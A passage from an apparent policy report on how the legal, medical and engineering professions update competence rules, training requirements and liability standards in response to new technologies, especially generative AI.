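Florida's approach is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose AI use, because a judge must establish that a lawyer used AI before punishing her for concealing it. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", even though the court was already suspicious. A lawyer who concealed her use of AI and made no errors would be almost impossible to catch. California's statutory duty of disclosure, which begins in January 2027, will be hard to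 enforce for the same reason.

Part 161 of New York's court rules includes both kinds of duty. Lawyers and parties who use AI must understand its capabilities and limitations, and must ensure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities (Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). A judge can check a submission's accuracy in minutes, but whether the lawyer understood the tool hardly matters by the time the question comes up, which is normally after an error.

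### When negligence law asks for more than the profession does

A client or patient can also enforce a standard by suing for negligence. Courts usually base the standard of care on what the profession already does, but occasionally a court finds a whole industry's practice unreasonable.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap, and with one, the captains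 would have known to take shelter.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied similar reasoning to doctors. Barbara Helling's eye doctors had treated her for years before they tested her for glaucoma at age 32, and by then she had lost much of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

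Most courts have not followed *Helling*. If they did, a doctor could be liable for not using an AI tool long before any medical board expected it. Courts normally defer to medical custom and let other doctors testify about what is standard, on the theory that judges and juries can't weigh a treatment's risks. Washington's legislature passed a statute the following year to restore the professional standard, but the state's Supreme Court later read it narrowly and left *Helling* in force. One weakness of the decision is that the court counted the price of one test, but testing everyone under 40 would take thousands of tests, and produce some false alarms, for each case found. An AI tool that screens every scan would raise the same problem.

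Hand's argument is strongest when a precaution costs little and plainly helps. Looking up a citation is such a precaution, but a lawyer who files invented cases already falls below the profession's own custom, so a client could sue her without relying on *The T.J. Hooper*. The case would matter more in a suit against a firm that reviewed 30,000 emails by hand and missed the one that an ordinary AI search would have found.

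Clients can sue for negligence without a regulator, but suits are slow and expensive. A client who sues a lawyer over a lost case generally has to prove that a competent lawyer would have won it. Even a client who wins may not collect the money. Two of Wilson's clients obtained a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute, far more than any court has fined a lawyer for AI errors. When Ohio suspended her, she still owed more than $647,000 in judgments.

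Malpractice insurers could enforce a standard earlier, by refusing cover to practitioners who ignore it. Johns Hopkins's insurer did this for robotic surgery. Insurers seldom publish their application forms and policies, so it is poorly documented how far they make lawyers' cover depend on controls over AI. In any case, they have less leverage over lawyers. Lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so when a judge fines a lawyer over a false citation, the insurer pays nothing unless a client sues. Most states, unlike Oregon and Idaho, also let lawyers practise without malpractice insurance, so a lawyer who dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without it.

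## Does required training make professionals competent?

A course requirement is easier to enforce than almost any other competence standard. When a lawyer renews her licence, for example, the regulator can ask for a certificate showing that she took the course. But the certificate proves only attendance, and attending a course changes practice modestly. In trials with doctors and other health workers, a course typically raised compliance with the practice it taught by about four percentage points. It is still unclear whether courses on AI make professionals better at catching AI's mistakes.

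### Technology hours for lawyers

In 2016, Florida became the first state to require lawyers to study technology. The Supreme Court of Florida approved the requirement in the same order as the state's version of the ABA's comment on technology, and nobody sent the court feedback on either. John Stewart, a lawyer who helped lead the push for the courses, told the ABA Journal that there was "almost no pushback" from other lawyers. New Jersey's bar association supported a course credit while opposing a comment on technology. A lawyer can finish a course and file the certificate, but can never be certain that she has kept abreast of technology.

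Courses also cost regulators little, because bar associations and private companies teach them and the regulator mostly keeps records. New York did not increase the total credits it requires of lawyers when it added one on data protection, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New CLE Requirement* (CLE stands for continuing legal education). Florida raised its three-year total from 30 hours to 33 to add three hours on technology. The Supreme Court of Florida later cut the total back to 30 but kept the technology hours, so lawyers there now give up three hours of some other subject.

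At least five states require technology courses. The last column of the table spreads each requirement evenly over the reporting period and counts one credit as one hour.

| State | In force from | Requirement | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 January 2017 | 3 hours in 33 every three years, now 3 in 30 | 60 minutes |
| North Carolina | 2019 | 1 hour a year, now 1 in 24 every two years | 30 minutes, originally 60 |
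| New York | 1 July 2023 | 1 credit every two years | 30 minutes |
| California | Compliance periods ending in March 2025 or later | 1 hour in 25 every three years | 20 minutes |
| New Jersey | 1 January 2027 | 1 credit in 24 every two years | 30 minutes |

North Carolina initially required lawyers to take an hour of technology training every year, according to LawNext's *North Carolina Becomes Second State to Mandate Technology Training for Lawyers* (2018). The North Carolina State Bar's *Continuing Legal Education Requirements* now require half that. LawNext counted New Jersey as the fourth state to require technology courses, but it apparently left out California, which requires an hour, according to the State Bar of California's *MCLE Requirements*.

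New York's required credit covers only cybersecurity, privacy and data protection. A state bar association committee recommended it in 2020, and the courts adopted it in June 2022, according to Hunton's *New York Becomes First State to Require CLE in Cybersecurity*. The requirement predates ChatGPT, and a lawyer can meet it without learning anything about checking AI output.

Enforcement mostly relies on lawyers' honesty. New Jersey's lawyers certify their own compliance and keep the records. California's State Bar audits compliance.

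### Few requirements are about AI

New Jersey has come closest to requiring lawyers to study AI. The state's Supreme Court acted on proposals meant to make lawyers more aware of the risks of AI and other new technologies. In February 2026 the state bar association asked the court to name generative AI in its definition of a technology course and to count courses on using particular software (Nobile, 2026, *Capitol Report*). The definition in the court's *Notice and Order* (2026) does both, but it also covers electronic evidence, data breaches and the oversight of outside vendors, so a lawyer can spend the whole required hour on one of those. The first reporting period ends on 31 December 2027, five years and one month after ChatGPT's release.

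*2026 CLE Rule Changes* (Peña, 2026), a list kept by a company that sells courses to lawyers, showed no other state adding a technology credit as of May. California encourages lawyers to spend their technology hour on AI. The State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources* include a one-hour course on generative AI that any organisation can teach to its members. The bar's Committee of Bar Examiners has also discussed adding AI to the practical training that 25 law schools without ABA accreditation must provide, according to The Law Reporters' *California State Weighs Rule to Make AI Training Mandatory in Law Schools*. The state's 17 ABA-accredited schools would be exempt. California has made at least one lawyer, Sepideh Ardestani, study AI, but only as a sanction for filing false citations.

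The Federation of State Medical Boards, New Mexico's medical board and NCEES have encouraged practitioners to learn about AI, but their statements do not require a course. *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care*, a notice from the licensing regulators' association CLEAR, describes the federation's policy as recommending compulsory courses. A regulator who read only the notice could easily think the federation had gone further than it had.

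### What a course changes

*Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund et al., 2021), a Cochrane systematic review, is the best summary of what courses do for health professionals. It covers 215 studies with more than 28,000 participants, most of them doctors. In 65 comparisons between a course and no course, the pooled gain in compliance with the practice the course recommended was 6.8 percentage points, and the median gain was 4.

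If 50 of 100 doctors already do what a course recommends, about 57 will do it after taking the course by the pooled figure, or 54 by the median. More than 40 still won't. Some of the trials counted patients instead of practitioners, so for those the figures mean that 54 to 57 of every 100 patients would be treated as recommended. Results varied widely. A quarter of the comparisons found a gain of 0.3 points or less, and another quarter found 13 points or more. Patients' health improved even less, by a median of 0.1 points.

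These figures leave out the studies at high risk of bias, which tended to report larger gains. The reviewers thought further trials comparing courses with no courses were unlikely to change the overall conclusion. The evidence was too weak for them to tell whether interactive courses work better than lectures.

The review also found that gains tended to be larger when the behaviour was simple, when the aim was to do more of something instead of less, and when participants received feedback. These are only associations across trials, but they suggest that courses would help with some AI problems more than others. Looking up every citation is simple and adds a step, so an hour's course might well teach it. Courses would probably help less with noticing that a fluent paragraph misreads a real case, which is much harder, or with relying less on a tool that is usually right, which means doing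 less of something convenient.

The reviewers last searched for studies in November 2016. Every participant worked in health care, so applying the result to lawyers and engineers involves some guesswork. Researchers can compare a doctor's prescriptions with a guideline, but a lawyer's files are confidential, and many of her decisions have no agreed right answer. Florida's lawyers had been taking technology courses for more than nine years when the state's Supreme Court decided in May 2026 that it needed a rule on false citations. The courses had evidently not solved the problem, but some of the errors came from people without lawyers, and no one has counted the errors the courses prevented.

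### Can training teach people to catch AI errors?

Doctors with far more AI training than any state requires of lawyers still follow bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. New Jersey requires one hour every two years, so a lawyer there would need 40 years to accumulate as much.

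The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

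Every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so the result cannot show what effect the training had. Untrained doctors might have done much worse or no worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, has the same limitation because the researchers randomised the doctors only after training them all.

Some studies compare people before and after training, or with and without it, but they measure confidence or general knowledge. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for American residents in internal medicine, held six times in the second half of 2025. The residents compared a chatbot's answers to a fictional case and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%. But 53 residents answered the survey before the workshop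 and only 44 afterwards, so the number who felt confident rose only from 32 to 35. If the nine missing answers all came from residents who lacked confidence, their absence would explain about 12 of the 19 points. Greater confidence may not help anyway, because a resident who wrongly believes that she can spot errors may check less.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) has a stronger design because it randomly assigned some people to role-play the training of a language model. They scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for the control group. They knew more about concepts and data, but the two groups did not differ reliably on recognising AI persuasion. The gap between knowing how a model works and noticing when it misleads could matter as much in a law office, although the study was about persuasion, not checking work.

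Checking AI answers does seem to be a separate skill. Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants, who stood in for early-career office workers, to study a technical subject with an AI model or with traditional resources. The AI helped on average, but some people gained far more than others. The ability to draw out good answers, filter them and verify them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. If that holds for professionals, a licensing examination in law or engineering does little to predict how well someone will use AI. But the study did not randomise the skill itself, so it remains possible that courses cannot teach it.

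Ordinary expertise still gives professionals partial protection when the AI is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Prior knowledge may have mattered so little in Anand and Idan's experiment because the participants were learning an unfamiliar subject.

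Training that only makes people suspicious could also do harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with AI. Helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice only 64.3% of the time. A course that taught them to distrust all AI advice might prevent some harmful changes but lose more helpful ones. Physicians need to get better at telling good advice from bad, which is harder to teach and measure than distrust.

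### Attendance or a test

A certificate of attendance doesn't show that a professional is competent. Under the Massachusetts rule on electronic records, for example, a doctor could qualify through three hours of courses without showing that she could use the software. Surgery eventually introduced an examination in keyhole skills, in which candidates have to perform timed tasks. A similar test for AI could use the method of the Pakistani trial, giving candidates AI-drafted work with planted errors and counting how many they find.

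The usual objection to testing professionals is cost, and a cheap test would separate competent people from careless ones poorly. Suppose a competent lawyer catches 90% of planted errors and a careless one catches 70%. If a test has ten errors, all equally hard to find, and the pass mark is eight, about 93% of the competent lawyers pass, but so do 38% of the careless ones. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 32, more than 98% of the competent lawyers and only 11% of the careless ones pass. The longer test is better, but somebody has to write four times as much material, and every candidate has to read it.

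Testing also creates access problems. If the test were online and unsupervised, candidates could use AI to find the errors, so a regulator would have to supervise it, perhaps in a test centre. A lawyer in Miami could get there easily, but a solo practitioner in a rural county would lose a day. If practitioners who fail lose their licences, places with few lawyers or doctors could end up with even fewer. But the test adds little to required attendance if failing has no consequences.

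A test on AI would also go out of date quickly. The keyhole surgery exam has lasted because tying a knot inside a training box is much the same task as it was in 2004. A test written in 2023 would probably have concentrated on court decisions invented by AI, which Charlotin now sees less often. Course material goes out of date too, but a teacher can rewrite slides in an evening. An examining body has to check that new questions are as hard as the old ones, so that candidates in different years face the same standard.

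Candidates in an examination also look for errors because they know the work contains them, but on an ordinary working day they may not look at all. Most of the lawyers whom courts have sanctioned for invented citations could surely have passed a test on looking up a case. Ardestani signed her motion without checking its citations, though she didn't need a course or examination to know how to check them. Testing is more useful for errors that a conscientious person could miss, such as a real decision cited for the wrong point or a plausible diagnosis that one laboratory result rules out.

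## What predicts a timely and enforceable update?

Regulators publish advice on a new technology quickly when they can derive it from a duty that practitioners already have. Binding requirements take longer, and most of those covered here appeared only after a court, a legislature or a government department acted first. Regulators can enforce these requirements easily only if someone outside the profession can see the mistakes. Seven cases, nearly all American, are too few to prove any of this, but research on how laws spread between states supports parts of it.

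### Seven cases side by side

Comparing the cases requires an arrival date for each technology, and several of the dates are judgement calls. For the lawyers' duty to understand technology, the date is January 1996, roughly when many lawyers first had clients they could email. For telemedicine it is 2012, when 42% of American hospitals could offer some remote care, according to *Telehealth among US hospitals*, although doctors did not use it heavily until 2020. The date for computer-aided engineering, about 1986, is a guess based on AutoCAD, a drafting program for desktop computers that went on sale in December 1982. Engineers probably began using generative AI in ordinary work about a year after lawyers did.

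The rule lag in the table ends at the first new binding text in any one state or territory. General duties of competence already covered all these tools, so "no new rule" means a profession has relied on its existing rules.

| Case | Arrival | Guidance lag | Rule lag | Discipline lag | Strongest text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' duty to understand technology | January 1996 | 1 year 3 months | 17 years 2 months, for a comment | About 12 years | Comment in most states, rule in Puerto Rico |
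| Lawyers and generative AI | March 2023 | 8 months | 2 years 10 months | 8 months | Rules in Puerto Rico and Florida, California statute from January 2027 |
| Keyhole surgery | January 1990 | 4 months | 2 years 5 months | Not established | New York's memorandum to hospitals, national test for new surgeons |
| Telemedicine | 2012 | 10 years before arrival | At least 4 years before arrival | Criminal sentence 3 years before arrival | State statutes |
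| Electronic records | 2010 | Not established | 5 years | Not established | Licence condition in Massachusetts |
| Computer-aided engineering | About 1986 | About 4 years | No new rule | Not established | Existing licensing rule |
| Engineers and AI | Early 2024 | About 6 months | No new rule | Not established | Existing licensing rule, with board guidance |

Telemedicine is the exception because the law came first. *The Development of Telehealth Laws in the U.S. from 2008 to 2015* (Schmit, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2019) reports 382 state telehealth statutes and regulations in 2008, some of them about payment, and 1,083 in 2015.

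In four of the five cases where advice followed the technology, it came within 15 months. Bar bodies issued two of these first advisory documents, and professional societies issued the others. New binding texts took between two and a half and seventeen years, and the slowest was only a comment. How quickly a profession appears to respond therefore depends on whether one counts its advice or its rules.

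Moving the arrival dates by two years reorders much of the table. The guidance lags for email, keyhole surgery and the two AI cases are within a year of one another, so moving any one date changes which profession came first. Surgery's rule lag is only five months shorter than the lag for lawyers using AI, and would be much longer if keyhole surgery had arrived in 1988. Even electronic records would rank ahead of surgery if records had arrived in 2012 and keyhole surgery in 1988. Only the lawyers' technology duty stays in the same position, which is last, however the dates move.

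But a two-year shift in the arrival date is more plausible for some technologies than for others. In January 1988 few American surgeons had heard of keyhole gallbladder removal, and by early 1992 four in five had adopted it, so its date can hardly move by more than a few months. For lawyers' use of AI, the date of March 2023 can only move later, because ChatGPT did not exist two years earlier. *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (Heidrick, 2026), a sponsored article, reports a survey in which the share of legal professionals using general AI tools for work rose from 31% in 2025 to 69% in 2026. If the arrival date is March 2025, California's guidance and Colorado's first suspension both came 16 months before it, and the first binding rule came ten months after it.

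The time between the first advice and the first binding text does not depend on the arrival date. It was about 25 months for keyhole surgery and 26 months for lawyers' use of AI, but almost 16 years for lawyers' general duty to understand technology.

The table makes the professions look more responsive than they are, for two reasons. First, it counts the first binding text anywhere. Any of the 50 US states could have acted first, so New York's two and a half years don't show how quickly standards changed for surgeons in Ohio. Second, the table includes only cases where somebody responded and left documents, so it omits any tool that no regulator noticed.

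### How rules spread between states

Political scientists have a larger sample when they ask why some states adopt a policy years before others. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, used event history analysis to study why states started lotteries. The data set has one row per state for each year in which it could still adopt the policy. A state that starts a lottery in 1974 contributes a row for every year through 1974 and then drops out. The analyst estimates the chance that a state without the policy adopts it in a given year, and how that chance varies with conditions in that year.

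Berry and Berry's data had 857 rows covering the 48 mainland states from 1964 to 1986, and only 3% of the rows recorded an adoption. States were more likely to start lotteries when the governor faced election that year and when more of their neighbours already had one. On these estimates, a state with a 3% chance of adopting in a given year would have had a chance of about 5% if one more neighbour had a lottery, and 9% if two more did. States with divided governments were also more likely to adopt, although Berry and Berry had expected single-party governments to act sooner because they need fewer compromises. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964* extended the analysis to 2007 and again found that competition within a region mattered, as did the lottery's growing social legitimacy.

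By the same measure, the remaining states were as likely to approve the ABA's technology comment in 2017 as in 2015. New approvals fell from ten to six, but the number of states that had yet to approve it also fell, from 38 at the start of 2015 to 23 at the start of 2017, so 26% of them approved it in each year. (These figures leave out Montana, whose date is unknown.) An average of 17% of the remaining states approved it each year from 2013 to 2019, but only 3% did from 2020 to 2025, perhaps because the willing states had all acted by then. Rhode Island's approval in June 2026 was the first in more than four years, and came in an order that also dealt with generative AI.

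Neighbouring states seem to have influenced adoption of the comment less than adoption of lotteries. Delaware approved the comment first, and Pennsylvania followed nine months later, but Delaware's other two neighbours, Maryland and New Jersey, have never adopted it. Georgia has not adopted it either, though four of its five neighbours have. The weaker influence is unsurprising, because a state loses money when its residents buy lottery tickets across the border, but it loses nothing when a neighbour adopts the comment.

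Licensing laws, which are closer to competence standards, do spread geographically. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) records when states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. About a quarter of the occupations were first regulated in California, New York or Texas. Before 1940, larger occupations tended to be regulated earlier, presumably because a board costs money to run. Later, the politics of the state government predicted timing better than an occupation's size did.

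### Harm that people can see

Seven candidate predictors are worth testing against the cases, starting with visible harm. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, so seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one predictor and can only show where a predictor fails.

Visible harm moved New York's health department to act on keyhole surgery, but only because the department collected injury reports. Some engineering laws followed disasters. The St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles collapsed in March 1928, killing more than 400 people, and California began registering civil engineers the following year. A gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 people in March 1937, and Texas passed its engineering licence law that year. But Wyoming, the first state to license engineers, acted in 1907 without a disaster, because unqualified people were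 drawing up maps for water claims. Across occupations, Carollo and colleagues found that states tended to regulate earlier where mistakes had serious consequences for customers, and that licensing later reached work where the case for protecting customers was weaker.

The pandemic gives the best measure of how much a crisis can speed up rule changes. According to Schmit and colleagues, the number of states that expressly allowed primary care by telehealth rose from 17 to 27 between 2008 and 2015. By July 2020, every state had relaxed its licensing requirements for out-of-state doctors. *Telehealth Policy Determinants during the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2025) found that states with higher death rates in nursing homes were more likely to keep the waivers, which lasted from 2 to 33 months.

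Leung, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found no such link for telehealth rules in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The number of states paying for care by telephone went from none to 43 in five years, but none of the state characteristics they tested, including COVID-19 deaths, predicted how many telehealth policies a state adopted. The two results are compatible, because comparing states can show only the effects of differences between them, and the pandemic reached all of them at nearly the same time.

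Among lawyers, harm prompted the update but did not make it quick. According to Colorado Lawyer (2026), the Colorado Supreme Court asked its committees to consider AI in mid-2023, soon after the first AI-invented citations made the news. It approved its amendments two and a half years later.

Arkansas's highest court amended its conduct rules on 11 December 2025 (*In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2025). Apparently on the same day, it ordered a lawyer to explain citations that the court could not locate, according to KTLO's *Arkansas Supreme Court questions AI use in court filing* (2025). The timing is a coincidence. The case cannot have caused the amendment, because the court had published the draft in June, after a state bar task force and a court subcommittee had studied AI together. The Arkansas order also came four weeks before Colorado's, so Colorado's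 drafters were wrong to believe that their state was the first to amend its rules because of AI.

Rules may be worse when they are written in a crisis. In a 2005 article, the law professor Roberta Romano examined the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She concluded that existing research gave little support to several of the Act's requirements for company boards and auditors, and that reformers had been proposing them for years before the frauds. Other scholars dispute how badly the Act has worked, but her account of where the requirements came from suggests that a crisis mostly speeds up the adoption of existing proposals.

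### Someone outside who checks

Standards are more likely to be enforced when someone other than the practitioner can check the work. Courts have suspended lawyers over invented citations, which judges and opposing lawyers can look up, but no medical board is known to have disciplined a doctor over AI.

How easily mistakes can be detected is a poor predictor of new rules. The FSMB adopted its AI policy in April 2024, long before any state court amended its conduct rules, though doctors' mistakes with AI are much harder to see than lawyers'. Easy detection may reduce the need for a new rule, because a judge who spots a false citation can punish it under existing ones. Florida's Supreme Court still wrote a new rule for false citations, partly to make the courts consistent, because judges there were already disagreeing about what lawyers had to disclose.

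### One authority, or one text

A body that can bind a whole profession can act quickly. On 28 May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the meaning of a signature on a court filing, and 18 days later the change bound everyone filing in the state's courts. The ABA's technology comment took almost four and a half years to take effect in half the states, because each state had to decide separately whether to adopt it. According to an ABA Journal column, a lawyer practising across state lines could face conflicting standards on AI, or none.

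But a proposal can also stall when a single authority controls the rules. California's Supreme Court has as much power over lawyers as Florida's, yet the revision it asked for in August 2025 will still be open to comment in January 2027. New Jersey's court declined to adopt the technology comment, a decision that covered every lawyer in the state. The Texas Medical Board could bind every doctor in the state, but its 2015 rule on telemedicine did not last.

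Without a central authority, states can copy a ready text, which helped in the case of the technology comment. In the 43 months after the ABA's vote, 21 states approved the comment. In the 43 months after ChatGPT's release, with no common text on AI, at least three states (Arkansas, Colorado and Rhode Island) amended their conduct rules or comments because of AI. The gap is large, even though the comparison somewhat favors the ABA. Its commission had spent three years drafting before the vote, whereas the AI count starts at ChatGPT's release, before states could have had rules ready to adopt.

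A ready text can also spread very slowly. The ABA published its Model Rules in 1983. Arizona adopted them in 1984, but Georgia took until 2000, Iowa and Nebraska until 2005 and Maine until 2009, according to the ABA's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. California was last, 35 years after the rules were published. Its state bar told the ABA Journal that it wanted to conform "without losing the precedent and history of the California rules" (*New York Makes Itself a 'Model' State*). The blog Wash Park Prophet (2018) reported that the court there adopted rules based on the ABA's in May 2018, effective that November.

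Jurisdictions can adopt a text most easily when it replaces none of their existing rules. Adding one clause to an existing comment disturbed no earlier decisions, whereas adopting a whole new code would have unsettled decades of California case law. This probably helps explain why so many states adopted the ABA's sentence word for word.

A state that is slow to adopt one text is not reliably slow to adopt another. Maine and Georgia took many years to adopt the Model Rules and still lack the technology comment. But Maryland and Mississippi, which also lack the comment, adopted the Model Rules in 1986 and 1987, before most other states.

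### An existing duty

When an existing duty covers a new tool, a regulator can publish advice without anyone's permission. The Alabama State Bar's 2026 opinion on AI creates no new obligations, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). It applies the general rules, as North Carolina's engineering board did with the duty of responsible charge.

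An existing duty can apply to a new technology without being amended. A Colorado Bar Association task force concluded that lawyers who refuse to use AI for work that it now does safely in minutes risk breaking the rule against unreasonable fees (Colorado Supreme Court, *Agenda*, 2026). The ABA's comment does not require lawyers to use any tool. If the task force is right, the fee rule already comes close to requiring AI for such work, at least for lawyers who bill by the hour.

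However, when an existing duty fits a new technology well, the case for binding text is weaker. New Jersey's bar association used that argument against the technology comment. A duty can also appear to fit when it does not. In 1990 some hospitals assumed that surgeons permitted to remove gallbladders by open surgery could also use the keyhole method, and patients were harmed as a result. Medical boards now face a similar problem with software that renews prescriptions without a doctor.

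### Pressure from courts and legislatures

Professional bodies tend to update their standards when a more powerful body might act first. SAGES tightened its criteria for keyhole surgery four months after New York's memorandum, and California's bar began redrafting its comments on AI only when the Supreme Court wrote to it. Lawyers elsewhere also watch their legislatures. At its April 2026 meeting, Colorado's conduct-rules committee discussed a bill on outside ownership of law firms and how it might affect the court's authority over the profession, according to the minutes in the Colorado Supreme Court's agenda.

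Pressure does not always make a profession update its standards faster. California's bar was still consulting on its comments when the legislature passed a statute on the same subject, and Utah's medical board learned of the prescription pilot too late to respond with a standard of its own.

A standard written by an outside body is binding but may suit practice poorly. The Massachusetts medical board had to soften the legislature's condition on electronic records, and SAGES declined to adopt a fixed number of operations like New York's.

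### What the profession stands to gain

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions constantly compete for control over kinds of work. A new technology can open up work that several groups want, or let outsiders do what only members used to do. His evidence was historical, and one chapter follows English and American lawyers from the 1880s as they fought off rivals such as banks and accountants. On this theory, a profession should act fastest when a new tool threatens to let outsiders do its work.

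The statistical evidence partly supports this. Carollo and colleagues identified occupations that suddenly faced more competition by using the arrival of European immigrants, who settled where earlier migrants from their countries had. States became more likely to regulate those occupations. In nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association was founded. Founding a national association had no such direct effect, which fits the ABA's experience of writing rules that states adopt on their own schedules.

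Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, took a more charitable view of licensing. They studied eleven occupations, with a closer look at doctors, and found that licensing in the Progressive Era, the decades around 1900, fitted better with customers' inability to judge quality than with practitioners' wish to keep others out. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a licence can both protect patients and raise doctors' incomes, and Carollo and colleagues found evidence of both motives.

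Self-interest explains some of the recent cases well. The Texas board's rule would have protected local doctors from a company selling video consultations. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants AI developers to be required to hold licences. Florida's proposed opinion would keep AI agents out of negotiations and depositions, which clients pay lawyers to handle, though the bar's concern about judgement is also genuine.

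Other cases are evidence against this. The New York State Bar Association's guidelines tell lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them, which costs members money. Surgeons had strong financial reasons to take up the keyhole method, and hospitals competing for patients had reasons to let them, so self-interest slowed the standard down. A profession's interest seems to predict what it will restrict better than how soon it will act. It is quicker to restrict outsiders than its own members' profitable habits.

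### Can it be wise to wait?

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it, and changing its course is slow and expensive.

The argument for waiting to update professional standards is that early rules address whatever went wrong first. In 2023 a chatbot invented court decisions, and most early advice to lawyers was about checking what chatbots wrote. By 2026 new reports of invented cases were falling and lawyers had begun to use agents. The Colorado task force points out that a compromised agent could not only leak a client's secrets but also send messages and take other actions through the firm's accounts. Checking citations does not protect a lawyer against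 this. Florida's bar issued its first opinion on generative AI in January 2024 and was proposing a separate one on agents less than three years later, as Robert reports. Massachusetts's requirement on electronic records lost its federal reference point three years after it took effect.

Mistakes of this kind matter most in binding rules, which are hard to undo. Carollo and colleagues found that states seldom repealed licensing laws, and that more than half of milder regulations, such as those protecting a job title, were eventually replaced by full licensing. If the same pattern holds within professions, a poor rule from 2023 would be more likely to be expanded than repealed.

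The argument against waiting is that harm is often heaviest at the start. Surgeons caused most of their bile duct injuries early in learning the keyhole method, and most American general surgeons had adopted it before New York asked for supervised cases. Waiting for better evidence would have protected even fewer patients.

Delay also gives habits time to form, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. In the survey Heidrick reports, more than half of law firms had given no training in responsible use of AI, and only 9% actively enforced a written policy. A regulator who waits until 2028 will be asking lawyers to give up routines they have practised for years.

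Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and advice is easier to correct than rules. SAGES replaced its first criteria on keyhole surgery after 29 months without having to repeal a rule. The pandemic licensing waivers were binding but temporary, so states could let them lapse. A permanent rule is safest when it describes what the practitioner must be able to do and doesn't name the tool. North Carolina's rule on responsible charge has lasted largely for that reason.

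## What follows for professional norms on using AI?

Professions can combine binding rules about what a practitioner must be able to do with guidance that they can replace quickly. This approach works well for checking citations. It works less well for a general duty to review everything AI produces, because trained professionals miss many of the errors. It is hardest to apply to AI agents that finish a job before anyone looks at it.

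### Why AI is harder to write rules for

Generative AI can write a lawyer's advice or choose the beam in an engineer's design, whereas email only carried the advice and drafting software only drew the lines. An ethics committee considering email only had to decide whether the channel was private enough, but with AI it has to decide how much of their own work professionals may hand over. NSPE's ethics board anticipated part of this problem in 1990, when it worried that engineers would let design software replace their judgement.

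AI's mistakes are also hard to notice. An invented court decision comes with a believable name, date and court. California's 2026 guidance, attached to the report by Mohebbi and Brewer, warns that AI tools' confident, human-sounding answers encourage people to trust them.

The technology also changes within months. Colorado Lawyer points out that invented citations surprised lawyers and courts in 2023, and that by 2026 the danger was nearly common knowledge. A surgeon who learned keyhole surgery in 1991 could expect to use the same instruments the next year, but a software company can replace the model behind an AI tool overnight without its users noticing.

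### Whether to name AI

Colorado's drafters wanted to avoid amending the rules every time technology changed, and they call the result "modest and neutral". Their comment mentions AI but adds no new duty. It would cover AI agents without a change in wording, though a lawyer who uses an agent would learn almost nothing from it. California's committee tried writing specific duties and had to rewrite the main one, on verifying output, within three months.

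A rule that names AI also has to define it, and the definitions so far are poor. California's guidance applies to "any current or future computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions", which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator. Rhode Island's guidelines, reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court committee's July 2026 agenda, use different boundaries for lawyers and judges. The guidelines for lawyers distinguish generative AI from older, less controversial AI such as spell-checkers. Those for judges also cover technology that learns from data, which would include a spam filter. California's June draft comments add a definition of AI to the competence rule, according to the State Bar of California.

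A loose definition of AI does little harm in a general duty to use judgement, since a lawyer should use judgement with a calculator too. It matters a great deal for a specific duty such as disclosure. If lawyers had to disclose AI use and the definition covered spell-checkers, every court filing would carry the same notice and judges would learn nothing from it.

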